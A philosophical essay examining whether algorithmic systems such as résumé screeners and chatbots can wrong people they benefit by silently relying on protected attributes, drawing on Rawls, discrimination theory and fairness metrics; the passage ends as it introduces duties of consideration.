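# Procedural justice as a test for algorithmic systems: whether a system can wrong the people it helps

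## Procedure, outcome and the claim that a helpful system can still wrong someone

Procedural justice is the fairness of how someone reaches a decision. Outcome fairness, also called distributive fairness, is the fairness of the results and of how they are distributed among people. A court that convicts a guilty man after refusing to hear his witnesses has reached the correct verdict unfairly. Philosophers, lawyers and psychologists developed both ideas for human institutions, and computer scientists took them up once software began to sort job applicants, borrowers and defendants. In *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) observe that most research in their field has measured outcomes and paid little attention to procedure. It is disputed whether an automated system can wrong a person by how it reaches a result, for instance by using her race or sex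 without disclosing it, even when the result is good for her.

Suppose a résumé screening program scores job applications and passes the highest-scoring ones to a recruiter. The application form has no field for sex, but the program infers from one candidate's first name and her captaincy of a women's rowing team that she is a woman. This raises her score just enough to put her on the shortlist. She is qualified and gets an interview, but neither she nor the recruiter learns that the inference made the difference. Sex is a protected attribute, meaning that law or morality restricts its use in decisions. The program's use of it is implicit reliance, because nobody supplied it as an input or disclosed that it played a part.

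A tenant might ask a chatbot how to word a letter to her landlord about a broken boiler. The chatbot infers from her phrasing that she grew up abroad, and it adds a paragraph on the local repair rules that helps her but that it would have left out for other users. Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, call this behaviour implicit personalization, in which a language model infers a user's background from cues in the prompt and changes its answer accordingly. Their opening example is the question "What color is a football?" A model can take the American spelling as a cue and answer "brown", whereas "colour" would have called for the black and white of a soccer ball.

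The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes algorithms that allocate benefits and burdens from those that provide information, and notes that the literature on allocation is larger. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study from OpenAI, makes a related distinction between third-person fairness, which concerns people whom a system ranks, as in résumé screening, and first-person fairness, which concerns the user talking to the chatbot. The study notes that people may use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's.

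This matters because places on a shortlist are scarce. If the candidate moves up, somebody else moves down. If that person is a man with an equally good record, he has the familiar complaint that he lost an interview because of his sex, and we need no new theory to explain it. The tenant's extra paragraph takes nothing from other users, so if anyone has a complaint about how the chatbot produced it, she does. Her case is therefore a better test than the candidate's of whether a system can wrong someone it helps.

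### The argument in four steps

1. People have claims about how others treat them, as well as claims about what they receive.
2. Reliance on a protected attribute can breach a claim about treatment.
3. A good result does not cancel the breach.
4. A system can therefore fail a procedural test while passing every outcome test, and can wrong a person whom it helps.

To harm someone is to make her worse off than she would otherwise have been, while to wrong her is to breach what one owes her, whether or not the breach makes her worse off. Harm without wrong is common. The runner-up in a fair contest, for example, is worse off than if the winner had not entered, but nobody has wronged him. The argument needs the converse, wrong without harm, and some philosophers think that discrimination can take this form. Whether someone has been harmed also depends on the comparison used. The candidate's example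 compares her position with the one she would have had under a screener that ignored sex, and by that comparison she is better off.

Step 1 draws on a distinction that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, between comparative claims, which depend on how other people fare, and non-comparative claims, which do not. The man who loses his interview has a comparative complaint because the employer treated a candidate better than him. The candidate and the tenant cannot point to anyone who was treated better, so any complaint of theirs must be non-comparative. For example, the candidate might complain that the employer owed her a judgement on her record, and the tenant that the chatbot's developer owed her an answer that did not rely on guesses about where she came from. Some scholars reserve the word "fairness" for comparative complaints and would call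 these matters of "justice". To that extent, a dispute over whether the tenant suffered *unfairness* is about terminology, and "wrong" is the safer word.

Step 2 uses the word "can" because not every use of sex need breach a claim. Schwöbel and Remmers (2022), in *The Long Arc of Fairness*, hold that a decision procedure is unfair if it follows ethically unacceptable principles, whatever its outcome, and that the use of race or gender in hiring may be such a case. But they also argue for procedures that take demographic differences into account to counteract past discrimination. They criticise blindness, the practice of leaving a protected attribute out of a system's inputs, because other features can serve as proxies for it. So their view allows some uses of sex. An employer who announces a programme to interview more women, and can defend it, is in a different position from one whose software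 favours women although nobody chose that it should.

The claim is harder to support for chatbots. Eloundou and colleagues suggest that a chatbot should perhaps avoid differences tied to users' names, because names are an unreliable guide to demographic attributes, but also that demographic personalization may in some contexts give users more of what they want. Neither point by itself gives the user a claim to be treated a certain way, since the first concerns accuracy and the second concerns benefit. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), a study of how ChatGPT's answers vary with a user's inferred politics, comes closer to such a claim. It objects that implicit personalization overlooks the intricacies of identity and reduces people to mere "feature vectors", which would apply to a helpful answer as much as to a useless one.

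Jin and colleagues offer designers a set of questions from three schools of moral philosophy, and each school's questions lead to a different assessment of the tenant's case. The consequentialist, who judges by effects, asks whether the tailored answer produces more utility than the plain one, and it does. Their deontological question is whether the use of the background breaks a law or regulation on privacy or discrimination, which is rather narrow for a tradition concerned with duties in general. The contractualist, who looks to principles that people could agree on, asks whether people would accept the practice after discussion and whether users know about it and have consented. The tenant does not know about it, and nobody asked for her consent.

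### Good for whom

The result in step 3 can be good in at least three senses. It can be good for this person, good for her group, or good in total, counting everyone's gains and losses. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025), which compares algorithms used in policing, mentions an argument associated with Mathias Risse and Richard Zeckhauser that such algorithms ultimately benefit minority residents because a larger police presence can reduce crime and victimization. Even if the group does benefit, a resident whom officers stop every other week on his way home from work may still be worse off.

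In hiring, one candidate's gain is a rival's loss. Whether women as a group gain depends on which other candidates the program moves up or down, and the overall benefit also depends on how well the people hired do the job. A chatbot's answer may help one person at another's expense, but it doesn't have to. Jin and colleagues urge designers to count the effects on the user, other people, and local and global communities, in both the short and long run, and to distinguish the user's satisfaction from her actual benefit. One of their test cases is the echo chamber, in which a model picks up a user's belief in misinformation and gives her more of it. The answer may please her but harm society and possibly her as well.

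The argument is most ambitious when a "good" outcome means one that is good for the person complaining. If the outcome helps only her group, or only raises the total benefit, she may have lost something herself, and that loss could explain her complaint without any appeal to procedure. Her complaint can't be explained this way if she has gained.

The best-known precedent for such a complaint comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published 1971). Rawls imagines a society that improves everyone's situation by closing certain offices to some groups, and even the excluded groups gain. The people kept out, he writes, "would be right in feeling unjustly treated even though they benefited". The passage supports step 3 a little less clearly than it seems to. Part of Rawls's reason is that exclusion bars people from the self-realization that comes with skilled and devoted work,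 which he counts among the main forms of human good. Someone who thinks discrimination is wrong only because it makes people worse off can therefore answer that the excluded people did lose something, though not money. Rawls's example also differs from the candidate's case in that the candidate gets in.

### Passing the outcome tests

Step 4 joins this moral claim to a simpler point about measurement. Outcome tests examine only a system's outputs, so two screeners that advance exactly the same people from the same pool will score the same on every such test, even if one used sex and the other did not. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) makes the point for groups: two models with identical distributions of predictions may apply entirely different criteria to different demographic groups, and an audit of outcomes would not reveal it.

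Wang and colleagues measured how far procedural and outcome tests diverge in trained models. They call a model procedurally fair if its internal logic is free of "any prejudice or preference" for individuals or groups due to their characteristics, so favour counts against a model as well as disfavour. To test this, they matched similar people from two groups and compared their feature attributions, which measure how much each input contributed to a particular output. They also ran three outcome tests, which a model passed if the gap between the groups was less than 0.10. Demographic parity compares how often each group gets a positive prediction. Equal opportunity makes the same comparison among people whose true label is positive. Equalized odds averages the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates.

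A model trained on Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income, failed the procedural test for sex with a score of 0.012, where 0.05 or lower is a failure. It passed two outcome tests, equal opportunity (0.099) and equalized odds (0.089), but failed a third, demographic parity (0.180). On COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, a model restricted to three features only weakly correlated with race got a perfect procedural score of 1.000 but failed all three outcome tests. Procedural and outcome results can therefore differ in either direction. The Adult model is an imperfect example for step 4 because it failed one outcome test, passed another by only 0.001, and relied on sex in a way that worked against women.

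Discrimination law similarly distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means that a practice neutral on its face falls more heavily on a protected group without adequate justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that demographic parity resembles disparate impact. A screener that advanced men and women at equal rates because it credited some candidates for being women would satisfy demographic parity but still raise the question of disparate treatment.

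### Rawls's three kinds of procedural justice

A bad procedure can have a good outcome only if people can identify a good outcome without looking at the procedure. Rawls sorted procedures on this basis.

Rawls distinguishes perfect, imperfect and pure procedural justice. Perfect procedural justice has an independent standard for the right result and a procedure sure to produce it. For example, if several men want to divide a cake and the fair division is an equal one, one man can cut the cake and take the last piece. He will cut equally because that secures him the largest share he can get. A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. It has an independent standard, since the court should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence, but no set of rules guarantees that result. Pure procedural justice has no independent standard for the right result, and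 gambling is an example. If people enter voluntarily into a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, the distribution of cash at the end is fair whatever it is.

*Procedural justice* (2015), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, classes both the cake and the trial as "impure" cases, in which the justice of the outcomes determines the justice of the procedure. In pure cases, an outcome is just because the procedure that produced it is just.

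Under pure procedural justice, an unfair procedure cannot produce a just outcome. A gambler who wins on a rigged wheel is better off, but his winnings are not just. Rawls adds that a procedure makes a result fair only when people actually carry it out, so a distribution cannot be defended on the grounds that fair bets could have produced it. Some hiring is like this. When forty applicants meet the standard and the employer can interview six, there may be no fact about which six are the right ones, and a lottery would be fair. If a program chooses by sex instead, the shortlist itself is unjust, and the employer cannot defend it by pointing out that a lottery might have picked the same names.

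A flawed procedure can still reach the right outcome when there is an independent standard for what that outcome is. The argument best fits imperfect procedural justice, such as a criminal trial, where a jury that tosses a coin will sometimes convict the guilty. It can also apply to dividing a cake, since a careless person may cut equal slices by luck. Similarly, a candidate's record may merit an interview even if the screener selected her partly for another reason, and a paragraph written for a tenant may state the rules on repairs correctly even if it was based on a guess.

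However, this gives the argument only half of what it needs. If a trial procedure is just because of the verdicts it tends to produce, the coin toss is bad because it is unreliable, and the guilty man it convicts has no grievance of his own. He has one only if defendants have claims on the procedure that do not derive from its accuracy, such as a claim to a hearing. Rawls leaves room for such claims when he says that trials should pursue the truth in a way "consistent with the other ends of the law", but he does not go on to say what those ends are. The missing premise is again step 1, and the classification shows where the argument needs it but does not supply it.

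Schwöbel and Remmers apply the scheme to machine learning more loosely. They pair procedural criteria, such as blindness, with pure procedural justice, and outcome criteria with perfect procedural justice. Read literally, the first pairing implies that any shortlist a blind screener produces is fair. They reject that conclusion because a program trained on historical data can reproduce past discrimination without receiving the protected attribute.

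### What makes a procedure fair

None of this establishes which features make a procedure fair. Social psychologists have produced the most widely used lists, though they study perceived fairness. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, who began the field in the 1970s, explained perceived fairness by the control people have. Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguish control over the process from control over the decision. Process control is influence over what evidence the decision-maker considers, how people present it and what rules govern its interpretation, while decision control includes the power to appeal. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, reviewed later studies and found that people's reactions to a procedure depend on how favourable the outcome was, so a beneficiary's satisfaction is weak evidence that the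 procedure was fair.

In 1980 the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed six rules, which Morse, Teodorescu and Bart (2024), in *Perceptions of Algorithmic Criteria*, apply to hiring algorithms:

- **Consistency:** the decision-maker applies the same procedure to different people and at different times.
- **Bias suppression:** self-interest and preconceptions stay out of the decision.
- **Accuracy:** the decision rests on good information.
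- **Correctability:** people can get mistaken decisions changed.
- **Representativeness:** the process reflects the concerns and values of those whom it affects.
- **Ethicality:** the process is compatible with basic moral standards.

The screener's credit for being a woman is hard to reconcile with consistency and bias suppression, unless the employer has a defensible reason for it. The chatbot's inference may be inaccurate, since the tenant may have been born nearby and typed in a hurry. Correctability is a problem for both systems, because neither woman can correct an inference she does not know about. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) gives a similar example from hiring, in which software may recommend applicants from every group at equal rates but still have a procedural problem if applicants cannot correct the results. It adds that a transparent process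 does not make up for outcomes that disadvantage one group over a long period.

Silently relying on a candidate's sex has two faults, the secrecy and the use of sex itself, and the correctability rule also helps separate them. An undisclosed inference about her hobbies would be just as hard for her to correct, though hobbies are not a protected attribute. If the employer told her it had inferred her sex and let her contest the inference, it would fix the secrecy but leave open whether sex should have counted at all. That question falls under ethicality, the rule that Leventhal's list explains least.

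## The view that a person can be wronged without being made worse off

If using a candidate's sex can wrong her even though it gets her an interview, some wrongs must leave people no worse off. Philosophers have argued that such wrongs exist mainly by describing cases and asking whether the person in them has a complaint. In a case from James Woodward's 1986 article *The Non-Identity Problem*, a ticket agent refuses to sell Smith an airline ticket because of his race, and the plane crashes, killing everyone aboard. The refusal saved Smith's life, but Woodward holds that it still violated his right against racial discrimination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* quotes his reason, which is that racial discrimination is unfair and stigmatizes people, however it affects their other interests.

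Woodward was writing about future people. A choice made now, such as using up natural resources, also affects who will be born. The people who later suffer from the choice would never have existed without it, so if their lives are worth living, it has not made them worse off. Woodward argued that it could still wrong them, because people have specific rights that do not add up to a single interest in being as well off as possible. Someone can therefore violate a person's right and leave him better off.

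Derek Parfit, who had set out the puzzle, replied that people would waive such rights. Hurley and Weinberg (2015) recount the exchange in *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?*. Parfit's example is a surgeon who amputates an unconscious patient's arm to save her life. Nobody thinks the surgeon has violated her rights, and Parfit infers that we do not violate a person's rights when we can be reasonably certain that she would consent. Woodward answered that the surgeon, unlike the airline, never infringes a right at all. Hurley and Weinberg find this incomplete, because he does not explain why the two cases differ. They object that Parfit counts only benefits, to the person or overall, as reasons for consenting, and so assumes the view that Woodward rejects. In their example, a plastic surgeon anaesthetizes a woman in her sleep and improves her appearance. He has wronged her even if she is better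 off by her own reckoning.

Parfit's reply also fits Smith's case badly. Nobody at the ticket desk knew that the plane would crash, so nobody could have presumed his consent. The reply is stronger when the benefit is foreseeable, as it is for an employer who knows that its software gives women extra credit. Even then, the employer can hardly be certain that a female candidate wouldn't prefer to compete on her record alone.

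The airline case is also weak because Smith suffers at the desk. Hurley and Weinberg themselves mention humiliation, anguish and insecurity. He also escapes only by luck. Someone who thinks only harm matters can say the agent wronged Smith by humiliating him, or by doing something the agent had every reason to think would leave him worse off.

### Marta and Helen

*Revisiting Harmless Discrimination* (Parr, 2019) describes a case called Law Firm that avoids these complications. Marta, a Hispanic woman, applies to several law firms. One firm's hiring committee accepts her application, but its members do not want to work with Hispanic colleagues, so they use their contacts to make sure her first-choice firm also accepts her and offers more generous terms. Because they conceal their motives, Marta is grateful for the help. Parr thinks the committee wrongs her without harming her.

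In this case the committee arranges the benefit on purpose, and Marta feels no humiliation because she never learns why. She also loses no offer, although Parr later writes as if the committee had rejected her. He does not mention the person who would otherwise have got the job at the better firm. That person may well be worse off and so have a complaint, but this would not explain why Marta has one.

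Parr had developed the underlying argument with Adam Slavny. *Harmless Discrimination* (Slavny and Parr 2016) criticizes the harm-based account, which holds that discrimination is wrong, when it is, because it makes people worse off. The account's leading defender, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, had discussed a case in which the head of a German university in the 1930s discriminates against a Jewish employee over promotion. The employee is forced to emigrate to the United States and ends up much better off than if he had stayed. A defender of the account can reply that the good result was a coincidence, that the act contributed to a harmful system, or that the man was worse off than he would have been if everyone had treated him properly from then on.

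Slavny and Parr's "conditions objection" is that harm is not a necessary condition of wrongful discrimination. They support it with a case designed so that none of these replies applies. Helen, an admissions officer at Cambridge, does not want to be around students with dark skin. She believes it would be wrong to harm them, so she rejects them only when she can get them into Oxford, which they like as much as Cambridge. The places at Oxford are additional, so nobody else loses one. She hides her conduct so well that it does nothing to encourage racism in others. In a later version, Helen rejects nobody and only adds the offer from Oxford. In the last version, the applicants prefer Oxford, so she benefits them. Slavny and Parr think she still wrongs them, and that her motive best explains why.

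Another of their cases is closer to the job candidate's. A disaffected teacher gives her pupils detentions they do not deserve, but spares those from ethnic minorities because she does not want their company. The spared pupils escape an unjust punishment because of their ethnicity, and Slavny and Parr believe she wrongs them too. This is less obvious than in Marta's case, because the pupils in detention have such a plain grievance that it is hard to judge separately whether the others have one.

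A defender of the harm-based account could concede that harmless discrimination is sometimes wrong, but insist that when discrimination does cause harm, the harm alone makes it wrong. Slavny and Parr answer this with their "explanation objection". Suppose Helen rejects the applicants and does not get them into Oxford. Slavny and Parr agree that her act is now harmful and that this makes it worse. But they argue that it is also wrong for the same reason as before, and that people can tell it is wrong without working out its consequences. This argument will persuade only those who already agreed that Helen acted wrongly when she did no harm. Slavny and Parr acknowledge that their claim about what people can tell is a conjecture.

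They propose a deliberation-based account, which keeps harm as one factor and adds the reasons that motivate the discriminator or fail to motivate her. They offer it only as an outline and do not settle what equal moral status involves. They also concede that a large enough benefit may defeat the wrong, which bears on step 3 of the argument, the claim that a good result does not cancel the breach. They write that Helen's act is most clearly wrong when the benefit is very slight, and they leave open the case of an officer at a much lower-ranked university who gets her applicants into Oxford. An extra paragraph about boiler repairs is too small a benefit to defeat the wrong, but an interview that leads to a career could be large enough.

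### What makes the act wrong

On Slavny and Parr's view, the reason behind a decision can make it wrong whether the decision goes for or against someone, although any harm makes the wrong worse. Suppose a recruiter, rather than software, shortlists the candidate because he likes having young women around the office. He has done her a favour for a bad reason, and she might understandably object. If he shortlists her because women have been unfairly kept out of the trade, his reason may be good. So on the deliberation-based account, not every use of a candidate's sex is wrong. The account also applies only where someone acts for reasons, and whether software can do so is a separate question.

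Benjamin Eidelson explains the wrong as a failure of respect. Thomsen (2023), in *No Disrespect*, calls Eidelson's theory arguably the most sophisticated of its kind, but rejects it. For Eidelson, respecting someone as an equal means valuing her interests equally with other people's unless there is good reason to discount them. This requires some effort to find out what her interests are, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination*. Someone can fail to do this without any hostility, for example by never considering how a decision will affect her. Eidelson differs here from Larry Alexander, who argued in 1992 that the wrong lies in treating someone according to a false judgement that she has lower moral worth. Alexander later abandoned that view.

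Eidelson's requirement about interests gives little reason to think that a decision disrespects the person it favours. A recruiter who gives the candidate extra credit for being a woman gives her interests at least their due weight, and discounts those of the man who loses the place. Even Marta's committee might not have disrespected her. Thomsen points out that Helen's wish to avoid certain students is not disrespectful in Eidelson's sense, because a person can dislike someone's company and still give her interests their full weight. The committee went to some trouble to find Marta a better job. To find disrespect here, we would have to add to the example that the committee cared less about her interests than about those of other applicants.

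Eidelson also discusses disrespect for people's autonomy, which gives the beneficiary of a decision more to object to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes paternalistic discrimination, in which someone confers a benefit on a person because of a trait and without her consent. For example, a ban on women doing work that others think is dangerous may keep some women safer, but it takes away a decision that was theirs to make. The chatbot's extra advice to the tenant is also based on an assumption about what someone with her supposed background needs. But the advice takes no choice away from her, since she can ignore it, so she has at most a slight complaint on these grounds.

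Deborah Hellman argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans a person. An act demeans someone if it expresses that she is unworthy of equal concern and whoever performs it has power over her. What an act expresses depends on history and social convention, not on what the discriminator privately thinks or how the person feels about it. Firing a woman because of her sex can demean her because sexists have long used sex to deny women equal standing at work, whereas firing her because of the number of syllables in her surname has no such history. An example from the philosopher Sophia Moreau casts doubt on the requirement of power. A male student excludes a woman in his class from a study group because of her sex, which seems to demean her although he has no power over her.

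A favourable decision can be demeaning too. If a manager tells his staff that he shortlisted a woman because women can't compete without help, he insults her while doing her a favour. Hellman's theory is harder to apply when a decision silently relies on sex. She holds that an act can demean without anyone suffering for it, but it is unclear what public meaning an inference has when neither the candidate nor the recruiter knows about it. In Marta's case, too, an outsider would see only a job offer and a helpful word to another firm.

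A further objection is that social meaning may not matter in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a tourist who utters a slur without knowing what it means. If it hurts nobody and he is not to blame for his ignorance, it is doubtful that he has done wrong. If it does hurt someone, or he ought to have known, then the harm or his carelessness explains the wrong. A defender of the theory could reply that meaning depends on the attitude that people could reasonably attribute to the agent in the circumstances. This version works better for secret acts, since we can ask what people would think of Marta's committee if they knew the facts. But they would then be objecting to the committee's reasons, so the theory comes close to Slavny and Parr's.

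### Bad motives without effects

The philosopher Richard Arneson objects that a bad motive is not enough to make an act wrong. He imagines sticking pins in a Justin Bieber doll out of unjustified hostility to the singer, knowing that this will not harm Bieber. Arneson says the act may be stupid, but it is a stretch to call it morally wrong.

Parr agrees about the doll, but answers that bad intentions can make a discriminatory act wrong only when the act has some chance of affecting the person it is aimed at. The committee affects Marta, while the pins cannot affect Bieber. The effect need not be harmful or change the outcome. The committee would still wrong Marta even if another firm would have treated her exactly the same way.

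Parr also has to specify what kind of probability he means. In one variation, the committee decides to discriminate against Marta only if the day on which it reads her application is sunny, and it rains. Given the laws that govern the weather, the plan never had any real chance of affecting her, but Parr thinks that the committee wrongs her anyway. He concludes that it is enough if the agent believes that the act might affect its target, if the evidence suggests that it might, or if it in fact does. He admits that he is relying on intuition and that others may disagree.

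Parr's condition gives the right answer about the doll, but it seems to conflict with his earlier article with Slavny. In one of that article's cases, a member of a firm votes against an applicant because of her skin colour. He knows that his colleagues have already agreed to appoint her, so his vote cannot affect the result. Parr and Slavny called this wrongful discrimination. Under Parr's later condition it seems not to be, unless the vote might affect her in some other way. Parr also does not explain why a harmless effect should turn a bad motive into a wrong, beyond showing that this fits the cases.

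Both running examples easily meet the condition, because the inference about the candidate changes her place in the ranking and the inference about the tenant changes what she reads. A program that inferred an applicant's sex but could not use that inference would be more like the doll.

### Whether disrespect makes an act worse

Lippert-Rasmussen objects to disrespect accounts because disrespectful discrimination seems no worse than respectful discrimination. He asks us to assume that animals and humans have equal moral status, and compares two people who perform painful experiments on animals for a small benefit to humans. One has good grounds for his false belief that animals have lower status, while the other knows that they are equals. On Alexander's original view, only the one with the false belief acts disrespectfully. But if either acts worse, it seems to be the one who knows that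 animals are equals.

Eidelson replies that both are disrespectful because they fail to give the animals' interests proper weight, and that the one who knows better also shows contempt. Lippert-Rasmussen then offers a case in which contempt seems to add nothing. As Thomsen retells it, two researchers, Red and White, perform painful experiments on people, mostly out of conformism. Both justifiably but falsely believe that members of the house of York have lower moral status than members of the house of Lancaster. Red experiments only on Yorks, while White experiments only on Lancasters, even though she believes they have higher status. Only White shows contempt, but it is not clear that she acts worse than Red.

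Thomsen turns this into a general argument. If a factor makes acts wrong, adding it while keeping everything else the same should make an act seem worse. Disrespect sometimes fails this test, so he concludes that it does not make discrimination wrong. But experiments are a poor setting for the test, because serious pain could easily hide a small additional wrong.

In Thomsen's more telling example, which involves no pain, Adam is forming a study group that will benefit everyone in it. In one version, he gives less weight to the benefit to Fatima because she is Arab, and does not invite her. In another, he discounts her benefit just as much but also enjoys the company of Arab people. The two attitudes cancel out, so her chance of an invitation is the same as if she were white, and he invites her. Thomsen thinks this invitation is in no respect morally bad, although we may criticize Adam's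 character and how he made up his mind. The invitation also meets Parr's condition, because it affects Fatima.

Thomsen argues that disrespect reflects badly on the person who acts and may make him liable to blame, but gives no reason against the act itself. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon has argued more generally that a person's reasons usually do not determine whether what he does is permissible. Someone who saves a drowning man in the hope of a reward does the right thing for a poor reason. Slavny and Parr reply with the case of a woman whose family will be killed unless she robs a post office. If she robs it only because she enjoys crime, they say, the threat does not make her act permissible. They also point out that Scanlon allows exceptions. For example, a man might be free to withhold a benefit from a woman, but not to do so because he regards her race as inferior.

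If Thomsen is right, Marta and the candidate can think less of the people who favoured them but have no complaint about what those people did. However, Fatima's ethnicity does not affect her chance of an invitation, because Adam's attitudes cancel out. Marta, by contrast, gets her second offer because she is Hispanic, and the candidate makes the shortlist because the program classifies her as a woman. One can agree with Thomsen about Fatima and still think that a person is wronged when a trait determines how others treat her.

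Thomsen also doubts that Helen's case shows what Slavny and Parr intend. Readers may be reacting to the risk of segregation or offence, to her breach of her duties as an admissions officer, or to her character. To test this, he changes her motive. Helen now has no prejudice and values all the applicants' interests equally, but she has made a drunken bet that she can subvert admissions along racial lines without getting caught. The case seems just as bad to him, so he infers that disrespect did not explain what seemed bad about the original. This objection is stronger against Eidelson than against Slavny and Parr, because their account covers all the reasons on which someone acts, and winning a bet is also a bad reason for sorting applicants by race. The example therefore doesn't refute their broader version, but they still need to explain which reasons are bad.

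### Whether the wrong is a hidden harm

Defenders of the harm-based account can also accept that the committee wrongs Marta and say that it harms her in a way that is easy to miss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several such proposals. Katharina Berndt Rasmussen suggests that being the object of a bad attitude is itself a harm, although it does not reduce a person's welfare. Ishida holds that discrimination frustrates a reasonable preference not to be discriminated against. Andrea Sangiovanni describes an "expressive harm", in which discrimination denies a person social recognition. Woodward himself was willing to say that violating a person's rights harms him, if harm is understood broadly enough.

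People may suffer harms they never feel. Slavny and Parr describe Diane, who spends ten years on a work of moral philosophy and then loses all interest in it. A colleague recognizes its brilliance and plans to publish it, but another colleague destroys the manuscript first, and Diane never finds out. Slavny and Parr accept, for the sake of argument, that this harms her. But Diane loses a real achievement, and they see no comparable loss for the pupils whom the teacher spares or the applicants whom Helen gives a further choice. They also object that if every bad attitude counts as a harm, the harm-based account no longer competes with any other view.

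Ishida's proposal has its own problem, which is explaining why it is reasonable to prefer not to be discriminated against. The reason cannot be that discrimination is harmful, because the preference was supposed to explain the harm. If the reason is something else, such as disrespect, then that explains the wrong.

A simpler suggestion is that discrimination always causes a local harm, meaning that it sets back one part of a person's life even if she gains overall. A woman whose employer fires her because of her sex has lost that job, even if she soon finds a better one. But if the disadvantage that makes an act discriminatory also makes it wrong, then every act of discrimination is by definition wrong in at least one respect, and many philosophers would rather leave that open. The suggestion also does not explain the cases of Marta, who keeps her original offer, and the candidate, who loses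 nothing by getting an interview.

If harming someone means making her worse off than she would otherwise have been, the committee does not harm Marta. Anyone who says that its attitude alone harms her is using "harm" in a wider sense, and so accepts that she can have a complaint despite being better off. A defender of the harm-based account who rejects this has to say that the committee did not wrong her, even if its attitude reflects badly on its members.

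## The view that decision systems owe people consideration and reasons

Marta's complaint concerns her ethnicity and the committee's reasons for acting on it. But even when a procedure involves no discrimination, an applicant may object that nobody gave her case any thought, or that nobody will explain the decision to her. If an employer owes applicants thought and reasons, it may owe them to the people it selects as well as to those it turns down, depending on what the thought and reasons are for.

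### Treating like cases alike

In *Proceed with Caution*, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2022) begin with the rule that decision-makers should treat like cases alike, which goes back to Aristotle. They think that no procedure is just unless it follows this rule, and that predictive algorithms break it wherever there is structural injustice, meaning that a society's institutions and practices systematically disadvantage some groups.

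Their example is an American mortgage lender whose software predicts very accurately who will repay a loan. It gives applicants with the same credit risk the same answer, whatever their race or sex. One applicant is a single mother whose career has gaps because she could not find affordable childcare. Two others are a couple in a district where lenders once refused loans on racial grounds, and which still has underfunded schools. A fourth applicant presents the same risk but has not suffered comparable injustice. The software treats all four alike, and Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach think this is a mistake. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

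1. A just procedure treats like cases alike and different cases differently.
2. In an unjust society, whether two cases are alike depends partly on how injustice has affected each person.
3. A system built to predict an outcome compares people only by features that help to predict it, so it leaves this out.
4. Such a system therefore cannot be procedurally just on its own, and the people who use it must judge which cases are alike.

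Premise 3 can be true even if the software makes no errors. Injustice affects both the information on the application form, such as a postcode, and the applicant's real chance of defaulting, so the predictions stay accurate for as long as the injustice lasts. Blinding the software to race does not help, since even a neighbourhood's average temperature can be a proxy for race. Districts where lenders once refused loans have fewer trees and more heat-radiating pavement. Blinding also makes it harder for the lender's staff to find out how much race affects the decisions.

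A formula cannot settle which cases are alike either. In 2012 the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a formal version of the rule. Let *d*(*x*, *y*) measure how different two people are for the purpose at hand, and let *M*(*x*) be the probabilities the system assigns to each outcome for person *x*. The system is fair if the statistical distance between *M*(*x*) and *M*(*y*) never exceeds *d*(*x*, *y*). Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach point out that somebody must first choose *d*, and that this choice is a moral judgement. The formula also covers only half of premise 1. It limits how differently a system may treat similar people but does not require different treatment for different people, so a lender that rejected everyone would satisfy it.

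Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach, who were writing about scoring models, assume that only people can make such judgements until trustworthy artificial general intelligence exists, which they considered distant. But a language model can read the single mother's account of her childcare and discuss how it bears on her application, so premise 3 does not cover every system that a lender might now use. This does not settle whether the lender should trust the model's conclusions.

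Premise 2 is more controversial. A critic could say that the four applicants are alike in the one respect that matters for a loan, and that making up for past injustice concerns outcomes. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach reply that someone who prefers a narrower definition of procedural justice can still accept the duties they propose. But if those duties exist only to make outcomes less unjust, they give someone with a good outcome no grounds for complaint.

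The main duty is to avoid "doxastic negligence", or carelessness in forming beliefs. A loan officer is negligent if she decides how to treat an applicant solely from an algorithm's output, without asking whether that output should settle the matter. She should consider whether there are options besides approval and denial, what is at stake for the applicant, and whether she has biases of her own. If she cannot tell how far injustice has held the applicant back, she should suspend judgement and give him the benefit of the doubt. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that this caution would not paralyse lenders, because an officer can suspend judgement and still act, for example by approving more loans to disadvantaged groups and reviewing the policy later. They add that speed has little value if quick decisions keep injustice going.

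This duty applies to favourable decisions too, since a belief can be correct and still negligent, according to Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach. A recruiter who interviews a candidate only because the screener ranked her highly is careless even if she deserves the interview, but it is less clear that he wrongs her. The rule that like cases be treated alike is comparative, so if the screener ranked her higher because of her sex, the complaint belongs to a man with an equally good record. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach demand caution because a decision may add to structural injustice, and that risk is usually smaller when the decision favours someone from a disadvantaged group. They would even let the employer count her sex if it had considered the obstacles women face and concluded that those obstacles made her case different. She can still object that nobody considered this.

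### Consideration

On the view that Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) offer in *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects*, the missing thought is owed to the candidate herself. Many scholars believe that transparent systems are morally preferable to opaque ones, but they disagree about why. Grant, Behrends and Basl answer that decision-makers have duties of consideration to decision-subjects, the people they make decisions about. These duties are both epistemic (about what decision-makers believe) and practical (about how they act). Using an automated system sometimes violates these duties, which is a weighty reason against opaque systems in high-stakes decisions such as loans and parole.

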